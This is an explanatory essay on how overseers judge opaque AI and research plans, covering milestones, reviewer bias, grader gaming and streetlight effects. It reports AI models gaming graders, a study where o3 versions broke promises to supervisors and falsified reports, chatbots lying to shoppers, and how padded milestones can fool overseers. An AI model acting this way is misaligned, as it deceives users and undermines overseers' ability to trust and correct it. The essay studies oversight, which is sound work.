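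Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part. Tempus has a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of adding all 1,000 parts without interruption, or about 4 in 100,000. Hora has a 0.99¹⁰ chance of completing a ten-part unit, or about 90 percent. Hora has to complete 111 units for each watch, but this takes an average of only about 1,170 attempts to add a part, while Tempus needs about 2.3 million. Tempus is therefore about 2,000 times slower. Simon's rougher estimate was 4,000, and he warned against taking the numbers seriously when applying the story to his real subject, the evolution of complex organisms.

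Research programmes get interrupted too, when governments change or key people leave. In the earlier example, the agency expected 200 units of benefit from the origins plan and 150 from the drug-trial plan. Suppose there is also a 10 percent chance each year that someone cancels the programme. If the origins plan is worth nothing unless it runs for all ten years, it has a 35 percent chance of finishing, and its expected benefit falls to 70. If the drug-trial plan delivers 15 units at the end of each year until it is cancelled, its expected benefit falls only to 88. The agency should now prefer the drug trials because their expected benefit is higher, so this preference isn't legibility bias.

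However, Simon's argument is about parts that last, and such parts need not look useful. Hora's ten-part units, for example, can't tell the time on their own. The origins plan could become much less vulnerable to interruption if each stage left behind stored blood samples or published measurements that another team could use, even if none of this brought a treatment visibly closer.

Reviews can also interrupt a plan. If the agency holds ten reviews and has a 10 percent chance of wrongly stopping a good plan at each, the plan again survives only 35 percent of the time. The danger depends on how often interruptions occur. With a 0.01 percent chance of interruption per part, Tempus would finish 90 percent of the watches he started. An AI that completes a long piece of reasoning in a few days faces much less risk of interruption than a ten-year programme.

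### What it costs to reject an opaque plan

Call a plan opaque if the overseer can neither check its parts nor follow the reasons for it. Let G be what the overseer gains from the plan if it is benign, compared with the best plan they can check, and let H be what they lose if it is harmful. If q is the chance that it is harmful, accepting it is worthwhile only when

(1 − q)G > qH, which means q < G/(G + H).

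When the possible gain and loss are equal, the overseer should accept the plan if it is more likely to be benign than harmful. When the loss would be 99 times the gain, the overseer should accept it only if the chance of harm is below 1 percent. The table shows what the overseer gives up, on average, by rejecting a plan with a possible gain of 100. A negative number means rejecting the plan is better.

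| Possible loss H | Highest acceptable chance of harm | Cost of rejecting if the chance is 0.5% | Cost of rejecting if the chance is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 99 | 90 |
| 900 | 10% | 95 | 50 |
| 9,900 | 1% | 50 | −400 |

Rejecting all opaque plans therefore means losing a lot when little can go wrong, but it is very valuable when a lot can. A funder choosing between mathematics projects shouldn't have the same rule as a government choosing who controls its power grid.

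The same calculation shows how much of the gain is worth giving up for a plan the overseer can check. Suppose the AI can redesign the plan so that the overseer can check it and be sure it is harmless, but this reduces the gain by t. The overseer should prefer the new plan if t is less than q(G + H). If the gain G is 100, the loss H is 900 and the chance of harm q is 5 percent, this threshold is 50, or half the gain.

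The overseer rarely knows q, though. For the plans in the last row, the decision depends on whether the chance of harm is 0.5 percent or 2 percent, and no one can estimate that reliably for an untried kind of plan. This uncertainty counts most against the plans with the largest possible losses.

### Why the most impressive plan may be the most dangerous

Overseers ask for many plans and choose the one that looks best, which can make them much more likely to choose a harmful plan than if they picked at random.

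Suppose that 1 percent of an AI's opaque plans are harmful in a way the overseer can't see. Harmful plans look better on average, because a plan that ignores side effects or exploits a blind spot in the evaluation can appear to achieve more. Suppose that half of the harmful plans look at least good and one in twenty looks spectacular, compared with one in ten and one in a thousand of the benign plans. Then about 5 percent of all plans that look at least good are harmful, and the share rises to about 34 percent among those that look spectacular.

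If the possible loss is nine times the gain, the overseer can accept any chance of harm below 10 percent. It should accept a randomly chosen plan that looks good and reject one that looks spectacular, unless the spectacular plan's gain is more than about four and a half times larger than the other plan's. Asking the AI for more proposals can make this worse, since with enough proposals one will always look spectacular.

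None of this happens if harmful plans look no better than benign ones, because picking the most impressive plan then leaves the chance of harm at 1 percent. *AGI Ruin*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a reason to expect that they will look better. People who rate an AI's output make regular, predictable errors. A system that learns to predict their ratings will also learn which outputs they overrate, and optimising for high ratings will lead it to produce those outputs. The strength of this effect depends on how the AI was trained. A system that never learned from ratings of its plans would have less opportunity to learn the raters' errors, but an overseer who keeps picking the best-looking plan would still select for plans that look better than they are.

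### Would checkable plans be enough?

Rejecting opaque plans sacrifices little if checkable ones can achieve nearly as much. Yudkowsky thinks they can't for the most important task, a "pivotal act" drastic enough to stop anyone from building an AI that destroys humanity. He argues that if people can't already carry out such an act, the AI's plan for it must rely on knowledge they lack, so they can't work out what the plan will do. He concludes that no AI output is both checkable by humans and sufficient to save the world.

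Yudkowsky compares such plans to the design of an air conditioner shown to people in the thirteenth century. They wouldn't understand why cold air comes out, because the design depends on physics they don't know, but they could feel the cold air if someone gave them a working one. The comparison is therefore good evidence that people can't always understand a plan in advance, and weaker evidence that they can't check what it achieves. Yudkowsky would answer that nobody survives a failed test of a pivotal act, and for that reason he isn't recommending that people trust such plans.

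Paul Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that the claim is "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He argues that in almost every field of research and development, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. He also rejects the idea that everything depends on one drastic act. He expects early transformative AI systems to learn smaller tasks with quick feedback and then combine these skills in large joint projects, at first with many humans involved. If he is right, even very ambitious projects can mostly be split into checkable parts, and an overseer who rejects opaque plans won't lose much.

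*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a later post by someone less optimistic, traces most of its differences with Christiano to this belief that solutions are generally easy to check. The evidence is mixed. Testing a computer chip is usually easier than designing one, but mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before one of them found the flaw. Even when checking a solution is easier than inventing it, checking can still be too hard, and Christiano's own work on obfuscated arguments shows how this can happen when someone is trying to hide a mistake. His reply is strongest for products that people can try out quickly, unlike a ten-year plan.

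Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, doubt that rejecting such plans loses much. They compare two ways of using AI to run a company. An "AI advisor" explains how each decision will improve something people can measure, such as selling at a loss to gain market share. An "AI CEO" follows a long-term strategy that has no measurable steps or short explanation and works only if the company sticks with it to the end. The CEO's strategy is almost exactly an opaque late-value plan, and Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies would be any better.

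They argue that intelligence has diminishing returns as plans get longer. Sophisticated weather models beat simple ones by a wide margin over a few days, but the advantage disappears in longer forecasts, because small uncertainties grow until nobody can do better than a rule of thumb. They think business and politics are similar. They also cite Swedish army entrance exams, on which the chief executives of large companies averaged about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and doctors about 1.2.

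The test scores are weak evidence. Executives of the largest firms scored higher than those of the smallest, so cognitive skill may matter for the job, and other skills that the tests didn't measure may matter more. The weather comparison is also flawed, because technology and wealth accumulate over decades, unlike weather, and in a contest a small advantage in foresight can decide who wins. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* points out that small improvements in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9 percent it has the same chance of completing 693. But the paper's experiments gave the models the plan, so the results show how well AI can carry out a long task, not whether it can devise a good strategy.

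Two readers of Barak and Edelman's essay raised other objections. One wrote that an AI needs to find only a single long-term strategy with a large advantage, so it isn't enough to show that most such strategies have none. The other objected to treating science as short-term work. Richard Hamilton outlined how one might prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, but it wasn't obvious that the outline would succeed until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. This is a good example of a late-value plan, though not of an opaque one, because Hamilton's first paper on the method, in 1982, already proved an important special case, and other mathematicians could follow it.

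Barak and Edelman's argument is most convincing for plans that depend on predicting the behavior of many people years in advance. The origins plan depends mostly on how a disease works, which won't change while the researchers study it. An AI that understood the biology better than people do could keep that advantage for all ten years.

### A proof that people could check but not understand

In September 2026, OpenAI's AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics, by proving that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds in a finite time. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 agents worked on the problem and exchanged 2.7 million messages. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer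 check every step.

People only had to check that the Lean version stated the right problem and that the computer accepted the proof. They did not have to judge whether any of those messages was a sensible step. As with Move 37 in Go, an exact rule for success made it safe to use a strategy that nobody had approved in advance. Lean also removes the danger of obfuscated arguments, because it checks every step instead of a sample.

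The project also had a milestone. Before assigning 10,000 agents to the problem, OpenAI had nearly 100 agents work for about 50 hours on a related question about the Euler equations, a different description of fluids, and they solved it. So a project may still produce early results that people can check, even if they can't follow its reasoning.

But Lean can confirm only that a theorem is true, and mathematicians had wanted more. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that they believed the 166-page proof was correct but had learned very little from it. "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who thought it could advance the field after serious rewriting. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University hoped that a deeper understanding of the equations would lead to new tools for studying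 fluids, and eventually to better models of turbulence and of the lift on aircraft wings. Those benefits would come late, and a correct proof doesn't guarantee any of them.

The health agency can't copy this approach, because it would have to carry out the origins plan before it could check the result. OpenAI could have thrown away a failed proof and lost only the computing time, so H was small and even a very unreliable search was worth running. If the agency's plan fails, it will find out only after it has spent ten years and the money, and by then patients may already have taken a harmful drug.

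## How well plans are judged before they are carried out

If the health agency drops milestones, it has to choose between the drug-trial plan and the origins plan by reading them. Committees of experts routinely choose research projects this way. The case against milestones depends on this method working reasonably well, because otherwise dropping milestones replaces one bad way of choosing with another.

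### Research ideas before and after someone tried them

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared experts' ratings of research ideas on paper with ratings of the same ideas after someone had carried them out. The ideas were all new ways of prompting language models, on topics such as bias, coding and factual accuracy. Human experts wrote 19 of them, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, wrote 24.

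Si and colleagues gave each of 43 researchers one idea, chosen at random within the researcher's preferred topics, without revealing its source. The researchers had three months and spent 103 hours on average. They could adjust the experiments but not the proposed method, and each handed in code and a short paper. Then 58 experts, who also didn't know the ideas' sources, wrote 181 reviews of the results. The table shows average scores out of 10.

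| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before execution, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. After execution, their scores fell by 1.0 to 2.0 points on each measure, significantly more than the human ideas' scores, and ended up slightly lower. It is less certain that the AI ideas were actually worse, because none of the differences after execution is statistically significant when each idea counts once. If each of the 181 reviews counts separately, the human ideas scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, but four or five reviews of the same project aren't independent.

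Si and colleagues first checked whether the researchers had made the AI ideas worse while carrying them out. The researchers had made about three changes to each idea, whether it came from a person or an AI, and reviewers found the human and AI projects equally faithful to the original proposals. Six AI ideas had called for people, such as native speakers of various languages, to judge a model's output, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Excluding these six ideas did not change the result.

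The better explanation is that reviewers noticed different things once they had results. When they read a proposal, they often assumed the method would work. One wrote that an idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed a significant improvement. With the results, reviewers could see that a method barely beat a simple alternative or used a lot of computing. They also noticed problems that had been there all along, such as missing comparisons with earlier methods.

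The sample was small and narrow. Of the 66 people who started, 43 finished. Only one person dropped out because of the idea, which was too vague to carry out. People given human ideas worked an average of 113 hours, compared with 94 for those given AI ideas. Prompting ideas are also unusually easy to test, and the gap found with a 2024 model's ideas is a poor guide to the gap for the models of late 2026.

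### The reviewers' mistakes and the AI's

Ratings of the AI ideas fell further after the ideas were carried out than ratings of the human ideas, which barely changed apart from the overall score. So reviewers weren't simply overrating everything on paper, and something about the AI proposals made them look better than they were. Perhaps the model had learned from many papers what a promising proposal sounds like, and much less about what happens when someone tries one, but Si and colleagues didn't test this. By assigning the ideas at random, they did rule out another explanation, that ideas picked for their high ratings tend to disappoint.

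An overseer who knows that a proposal comes from an AI could subtract a couple of points from its rating. That would correct the average but wouldn't help to choose among the AI's proposals, because ratings before and after execution were almost unrelated. The correlation between overall scores was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. AI ideas rated more exciting before execution tended to be rated less exciting afterwards (−0.32). These figures are rough. With only 19 human ideas, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. Reviewers may be better judges than these results suggest, but the study provides no evidence that they could have picked out the best idea.

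This weakens Lindner's argument that people can recognise good research proposals they could never have written. The reviewers in this study thought highly of many proposals that achieved little.

The result gives some support to milestones, since 100 hours of work revealed what careful reading had missed. But a four-page paper written after three months is also an early result, so an idea that needed three years to produce results would have scored badly in the second round too. The study therefore shows that reading a plan is a poor way to predict its early results, but not how well reading predicts later ones.

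Better writing can also mislead a judge. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, used 26 pairs of research ideas, each with a version that researchers had carried out and a rewrite that nobody had tested. A judge who saw only the text preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and access to other documents did not prevent this. Some of those rewrites may have been better, but the judge had no way to know.

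### Do reviewers mark down unfamiliar research?

Random mistakes would make the agency choose badly without favouring either plan. The origins plan is more at risk from reviewers who consistently mark down unfamiliar ideas. Unfamiliar plans are not always late-value plans, but a plan that starts by questioning what everyone believes about a disease is likely to be both.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested this in a real competition for research funding at an American medical school. They had 142 medical researchers each score 15 randomly assigned proposals from a pool of 150 on diseases of the hormone system, for a total of 2,130 scores. Applicants and reviewers didn't know each other's names, and the reviewers never met. A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords. Boudreau and colleagues measured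 novelty by the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a large database of medical papers.

In the simplest model, the most novel proposal would score about 2.7 points lower than the least novel one on a scale from 1 to 10. But among the less novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score, and the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth. This part of the analysis used only 689 of the scores because it needed information on applicants' earlier work, which was available only for the university's own staff.

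The study can't settle whether this was a bias, because nobody can assign novelty to proposals at random and, as Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge, very novel projects may really do worse on average. An earlier working paper on the competition, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), found that doubts about feasibility could account for only a minority of the penalty. It also matters that scores for novel proposals varied no more than scores for the rest. They should have varied more if some reviewers had seen a likely failure and others a possible breakthrough, so this result counts against the hope that reviewers give bold plans credit for their potential.

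Reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field. The closest reviewers scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant reviewers did, and because the assignment was random, closeness itself must have caused the difference. Boudreau and colleagues think this happens because experts see more of a proposal's flaws. If the agency sends the origins plan to specialists in early brain changes and the drug-trial plan to general physicians, the origins plan could lose a point for that reason alone.

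Other work on grants has reached similar conclusions. In *Peer review*, Gallo and Schmaling (2022) gave reviewers made-up assessments of proposals, varying the risks and weaknesses described. The risks predicted the reviewers' scores more strongly than the strengths did. Reviewers' willingness to take risks did not predict their scores, so choosing bolder reviewers might not lead to bolder choices. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, a review of the evidence, concludes that peer review is "probably anti-innovation".

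### Papers that readers recognise late

Other scientists can judge published research by its results, but they may take years to do so. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) followed the citations of 1,056,936 research articles from 2001, in all disciplines. They counted an article as novel if it combined earlier knowledge in a new way. They found that novel papers gained recognition late and were less likely to be among the most cited in their first few years. Novel papers also tended to appear in journals with a lower impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles.

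This study examines an early measure of finished work, so it supports critics of milestones more directly than it supports doubts about reviewers. An agency that rewarded researchers for citations after three years would use a checkable milestone that many of the most original papers fail. The same problem can affect how plans are judged beforehand, because panels that look at an applicant's recent citations rely on the same early measure.

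### A later study that disagrees

Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, reached the opposite conclusion about reviewers. They studied about 27,000 submissions to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences, including rejected manuscripts, which studies of published papers leave out. They measured a paper's novelty by how unusual the rarest combinations of journals in its reference list were.

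The journals accepted the most novel fifth of manuscripts 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, and the average acceptance rate was 32 percent. Across the journals with such data, outside reviewers neither favoured nor penalised novelty. The preference came mostly from editors, who favoured the more novel papers among those that reviewers liked equally. At *Cell*, a leading biology journal, this advantage was 18 points.

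Novel papers did best when most of their references were combined in conventional ways. Teplitskiy and colleagues also measured how conventional a paper's typical combination of references was, and the most conventional fifth had an advantage of almost 20 points. A paper can score high on both measures if it adds a few surprising connections to a well-known body of work. About half of the manuscripts that *Cell* rejected are missing from the data because nobody could trace them to a later publication. If many of those were very novel papers that no journal accepted, the true advantage of novelty is smaller. *Higher novelty longer handling process* (Information Matters, 2022), which draws on about 700,000 publications, indicates that journals also take longer to handle more novel papers.

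Teplitskiy and colleagues cite a model by Gross and Bergstrom that could explain, without assuming anyone is biased, why reviewers dislike novelty in grant proposals but not in manuscripts. A surprising idea is, by definition, one that reviewers think is probably wrong. The author of a manuscript has results that can change their minds, but a grant applicant does not.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a conventional idea has an 80 percent chance of being right and is worth 1 unit if it is, while a surprising idea has a 10 percent chance and is worth 5. Before any experiments, the conventional idea has an expected value of 0.8 and the surprising one 0.5, so a fair reviewer picks the conventional one. If an experiment then raises the surprising idea's chance to 70 percent, its expected value rises to 3.5, more than the 1 unit the conventional idea would be worth if it were certain to be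 right.

An early result may help an unfamiliar plan more than anything else. An agency that doubts the origins plan in year one could prefer it by year six because the blood test worked. Without milestones, reviewers would have only the plan's arguments to go on, which they find hardest to believe. Early results help only if someone funds the work up to that point, and they don't help plans that have nothing to show until the end.

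### Proposals written for the judge

Applicants know roughly what reviewers like. *The Drawbacks of Project Funding for Epistemic Innovation* compares five large European and Dutch research grants, awarded for detailed proposals, with three Spinoza prizes. The grant proposals contained risky elements, but never at their core, so these could fail without endangering the project. The grant holders said they did this to get through a highly selective review. A panel that reads such proposals may conclude that applicants have few bold plans, when the applicants have just not submitted them.

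An AI can adapt to its judges much more thoroughly, because developers can train it on the judges' scores. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) did this at Meta in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They had one language model extract a research goal and a rubric from each of a set of published papers. The rubric listed ten things that a good plan for that goal should contain. They then trained another model, Qwen3-30B, to write plans. An unchanged copy of Qwen3-30B, which could see the rubric, graded each plan by the share of items it handled without breaking any of seven general rules, such as being specific and not wasting effort.

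Machine learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans the model wrote for 100 research goals before and after this training. They preferred the trained model's plans 70 percent of the time and expected better results from them 73 percent of the time. But they chose those plans only 36 percent of the time when asked which had fewer unnecessary steps, and 44 percent when asked which was clearer to carry out. Nobody carried out any of the plans. The reviewers in Si and colleagues' study had also expected better results from the proposals whose ratings later fell the most.

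Training also taught the model some habits that raised only its own grader's scores. In early experiments the plans grew much longer, since a longer plan is likely to touch on more items, so Goel and colleagues limited them to 750 words. The grader's scores kept rising throughout training, but after about 120 steps a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, no longer rated the plans as improving. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have led the grader to score them too highly. The grader scored them higher for their use of money and effort, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored them lower. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version of the model from step 100.

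A rubric can also require the method that earlier researchers happened to use. In one example, the goal was to improve the documentation that helps AI models use software tools. One rubric item required a trial-and-error method, although the goal didn't ask for one. A plan with a better method that didn't involve trial and error would lose a mark. Experts judged 84 percent of rubric items to be necessary for a good plan, so this problem may be uncommon, but it would most affect plans unlike anything in the published literature.

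### Models that side with the grader

A model can pick up habits that its grader rewards without representing the grader at all. A more worrying case is a model that works out what the grader rewards and does that instead of what people asked for. The two cases are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believed. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty; in the other's, this was reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor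 not to use a certain editing tool, though using it would let the copy complete a coding task.

The copy from late in training broke its promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Early in training, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences, such as for single or double quotation marks in code. Later versions sided with the grader more on average across 14 kinds of task, but the increase was clear on some tasks and doubtful on others.

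The 9 percent matters as much as the 87, because the late version was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader wanted honesty. A model that tries to please its grader would therefore propose excellent plans to an overseer who could recognise them. If the reviewers can't tell which ideas will work, it would instead propose whatever they mistake for a good plan.

### Padding a plan with easy milestones

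Bringing milestones back doesn't solve this problem if the proposer chooses them. Suppose a plan has a 20 percent chance of reaching the only milestone that reveals something about its prospects. The proposer adds nine others, each with a 95 percent chance of success, such as recruiting volunteers, installing freezers and publishing a protocol. The agency continues any plan that reaches at least eight of its ten milestones.

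If the ten results are independent, the plan passes 94 percent of the time. Even when it misses the one milestone that matters, it passes 93 percent of the time. An agency that knows only that the plan passed should raise its estimate that the plan reached that milestone from 20 to 21 percent.

All nine milestones could be genuine. The origins plan does need volunteers and freezers, but it would get them just as easily if its central guess were wrong. Counting milestones, like counting rubric items, gives each one the same weight. For each milestone, the agency should instead ask how likely the plan would be to reach it if the plan were going to fail, and give little weight to those it would reach anyway.

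Padding can also keep a bad rule from undervaluing a good plan. In the earlier two-plan model, a rule that relied on one uninformative milestone made plan B worthless. With the nine easy milestones added, it would be worth 18.5 units, close to its full value of 20. Human researchers seem to have found a similar method. In the interviews for *Rethinking success, integrity, and culture in research (part 2)*, some said they had heard of applicants who won funding for work they had already finished, which they could easily deliver on time, and spent the money on research too innovative to get funded. But the same method works for a poor plan, so an agency that lets everyone use it pays for reviews that give it no useful information.

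Neither Goel's nor Højmark's team let a model set its own milestones, so there is no direct evidence that AI systems pad plans in this way. But their results make it likely that a model would learn to do so if its reward depended on how many milestones it reached.

### Showing the judge a simulated outcome

Judges might do better if they could see what a proposal would lead to before they rated it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this with chatbots that advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Developers often train such chatbots on ratings that users give straight after a conversation. When Liang and colleagues trained chatbots this way, with a language model playing the user, satisfaction rose during training but the benefit to the user fell. In one example, a shopper needed an 8K television, and the chatbot claimed that two of the three on offer were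 8K when none were.

In the proposed alternative, a language model simulates what the user would decide after the conversation and how that decision would turn out. The evaluator sees this simulated outcome before giving a rating.

A simplified example shows why this helps. Suppose the television is worth 1 to the shopper if it has the right resolution and −1 if it doesn't. After the conversation, the shopper believes with probability b that it does, so the purchase seems worth

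b − (1 − b) = 2b − 1.

The chatbot can raise this number by lying, because lying raises b. If the evaluator instead sees simulated outcomes, in which the television has the right resolution with probability p, the average is 2p − 1. Nothing the chatbot says about the television changes p, so it can get a better rating only by steering the shopper towards a television with a higher p, or away from buying one at all. The simulation doesn't have to be perfect, as long as its errors don't depend on what the chatbot says.

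Liang and colleagues then tested the two kinds of chatbot on 200 people in the shopping task. Benefit is −1 for buying something unsuitable and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable purchase, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
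| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the user | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

In the first row, people were equally happy with both chatbots until they found out what they had bought, so an immediate judgement can be a very poor guide. The chatbot trained with simulated outcomes had practised only on shopping, but its improvement carried over to other subjects, and it did better than the original model on tests of whether a model makes things up.

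A ten-year research programme is much harder to simulate than a purchase. Simulating the purchase of a television can rely on known facts, such as whether it has 8K resolution, but simulating the origins plan would depend on how Alzheimer's disease begins, which the plan is meant to find out. Liang and colleagues expect that long, multi-stage processes will need more elaborate simulations than theirs. Training an AI on simulated outcomes would also bring back the risk of reward hacking that comes with outcome-based approval.

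Simulation protects an overseer from being swayed by a persuasive proposer, but it can't supply knowledge that nobody has. A simulator that learned from the existing literature would probably show the origins plan failing about as often as sceptical reviewers expect. It could be more useful for the parts of the plan that resemble earlier projects, such as getting enough healthy volunteers to keep coming back for seven years.

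## The streetlight effect when many parties search

A policeman finds a drunk man looking for his keys under a streetlight and helps him search. After a while, the policeman learns that the man lost them in the park. He asks why the man is looking here, and the man says this is where the light is.

Sensible people can end up searching under the streetlight, like the foolish man in the story, when several of them search at once. Good's theorem, that free information can't hurt an ideal decision-maker, doesn't apply to several health agencies that learn from one another's research, because each can leave the risky work to the others.

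### How one decent result can end a search

*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) models a group of searchers choosing among projects of unknown value. Each project pays a low, medium or high amount (L, M or H), and everyone knows how likely each amount is. In the first period, the searchers pick in turn and see one another's choices. They all then learn what the chosen projects pay and pick again in the second period. Any number of searchers can share a project without reducing its payoff, and each earns the total from both periods.

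Suppose five searchers face five projects, each of which pays 0, 4 or 10 with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An untried project then pays 2.2 on average. At first all five look equally good, so a searcher loses nothing by picking one that nobody else has picked, and the searchers spread out. The probability that at least one of them finds a 10 is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. The best of the five pays 6.15 on average, so each searcher expects 2.2 + 6.15 = 8.35.

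Now suppose everyone learns at the start that one particular project pays 4. A searcher who takes it twice gets 8. One who tries an unknown project first gives up 4 − 2.2 = 1.8 in the first period and gains only 0.1 × (10 − 4) = 0.6 in the second. So nobody explores, each searcher gets 8 instead of 8.35, and the group never finds a 10. In general, this happens when

M − (p_L L + p_M M + p_H H) > p_H (H − M).

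The left side is what a searcher gives up by exploring, and the right side is what that searcher can expect to gain.

None of the searchers has made a mistake. But if one of them finds a 10, all five can use it, so a single attempt adds 5 × 0.6 = 3 to the group's expected payoff and subtracts 1.8. The searcher who makes the attempt bears the whole loss and gets a fifth of the gain. If four searchers tried the four unknown projects and the fifth took the 4, the group's expected total would be 43.1 instead of 40. But each searcher would rather be the fifth, who would expect 10.1, than one of the other four, who would each expect 8.3.

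The drop from 8.35 to 8 understates the harm, because the 8.35 includes cases where that project pays nothing. If the project pays 4 and nobody knows this, each searcher's expected payoff is 8.62.

The effect depends on how much the revealed project is worth. In this example, if the medium project is worth between 2.5 and about 4.3, revealing it stops all exploration and leaves the group worse off than with no information. If it is worth slightly less, some searchers still explore, but the group can still end up worse off because too few of them do. If it is worth more, taking it twice is better than searching blind. If the revealed project is worth 0, everyone avoids it and tries the other four. If it is worth 10, everyone takes it twice and gets 20.

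### Rubies and diamonds

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the model in an online experiment. In the main version, 120 people in groups of five chose among five mountains, each hiding a topaz, a ruby or a diamond with probabilities of 60, 20 and 20 percent. In one set of payoffs, the gems were worth 1, 6 and 11. In some rounds, the players saw which gem one mountain held before they started.

Seeing a ruby lowered a group's payoff by about 5 percent compared with seeing nothing. When there was a diamond to find, groups without information always found it, and seeing a ruby lowered a group's chance of finding it by 56 percent. The theory predicts that players who have seen a ruby will explore none of the unknown mountains, but they explored 45 percent of them, so the effect was weaker than predicted. Seeing a topaz made no significant difference.

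In the first period, groups that had seen a ruby earned 4.8 units more than groups without information, but in the second they earned 8.0 units less. An overseer who compared the groups after the first period would have concluded that the information was helping.

Competition reduced the effect. In another version, only the first three players to pick a mountain earned anything from it. Seeing a ruby then had no significant effect on payoffs. It still reduced exploration by 20 percentage points and the chance of finding a diamond by about 24 points, though the evidence for the second reduction is weak. When only the first player to pick a mountain earned anything from it, players had to spread out whether or not they saw a ruby, and seeing one did not reduce exploration.

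### Genes that looked promising

Hoelzemann and colleagues looked for this effect outside the laboratory, in research on the genetic causes of disease. In 1982 a study found a moderate link between Tangier disease, which causes very low levels of HDL cholesterol, and a gene called APOA1. Researchers focused on that gene and did not identify the real cause, ABCA1, until 1999. Early findings on Gardner syndrome, a colon disorder, were all weak. Researchers searched more widely and found the responsible gene in 1991, although the two diseases had received a similar number of publications.

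Hoelzemann and colleagues ran a broader test using a database that scores the evidence linking each gene to each disease. They classified diseases by the best gene that researchers had found by 2000 and followed the research until 2019. In their main estimates, which cover 3,864 diseases, a breakthrough was 16 percentage points less likely and took 2.8 years longer when the best early gene was of medium value than when all the early genes were weak.

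These figures match the results for diseases with more than 25 publications. The main analysis starts from 5,519 diseases, including less studied ones, and finds differences of 10.5 points and 1.7 years. When the sample includes diseases with as few as six publications, the difference in breakthroughs shrinks to 4 points and is no longer statistically significant, so the size of the effect is much less certain than the headline result suggests.

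Research on a disease may also seem stuck on a medium gene because the disease has no better one. Among diseases with a breakthrough by 2019, a medium early find was associated with a delay of only 0.7 years, which was not statistically significant. The yearly data support the streetlight effect better. After researchers found a medium gene, they explored about 24 percent fewer new genes per paper, with no sign of a decline beforehand.

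Hoelzemann and colleagues also tried to isolate cause and effect with an instrumental variable, which influences the early findings but ideally has no other connection to later breakthroughs. Their instrument relied on the fact that a human gene is cheaper to study if mice have a version of it, so researchers tend to study such genes first. The share of these genes that turn out to be of medium value varies by disease. It was 7 of 27 for Tangier disease and 2 of 23 for Gardner syndrome.

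This method gave much larger estimates, with breakthroughs 60 percentage points less likely and almost 16 years later. The estimates were larger partly because the comparison group now included diseases that had already had a breakthrough by 2000. The instrument may well be connected to breakthroughs in other ways too, because a disease with many medium genes among the convenient ones may have fewer excellent genes to find. The result supports the direction of the effect but is weak evidence of its size.

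Competition seemed to help here too. A medium early find lowered the chance of a breakthrough by 17 percentage points among the diseases with the fewest research leaders, and by a statistically insignificant 4 points among those with the most. But the second estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be as large as the first.

### Several agencies, or thousands of AI agents

Suppose five health agencies fund Alzheimer's research and publish their results. In year three, one agency's drug trials produce a fairly good treatment. Every agency can now build on it, and each can hope that another will pay for the origins plan. Milestones make this more likely because they give everyone an early result from the drug-trial plan and nothing comparable from the origins plan. All five agencies could therefore neglect the origins plan even if none of them had a legibility bias.

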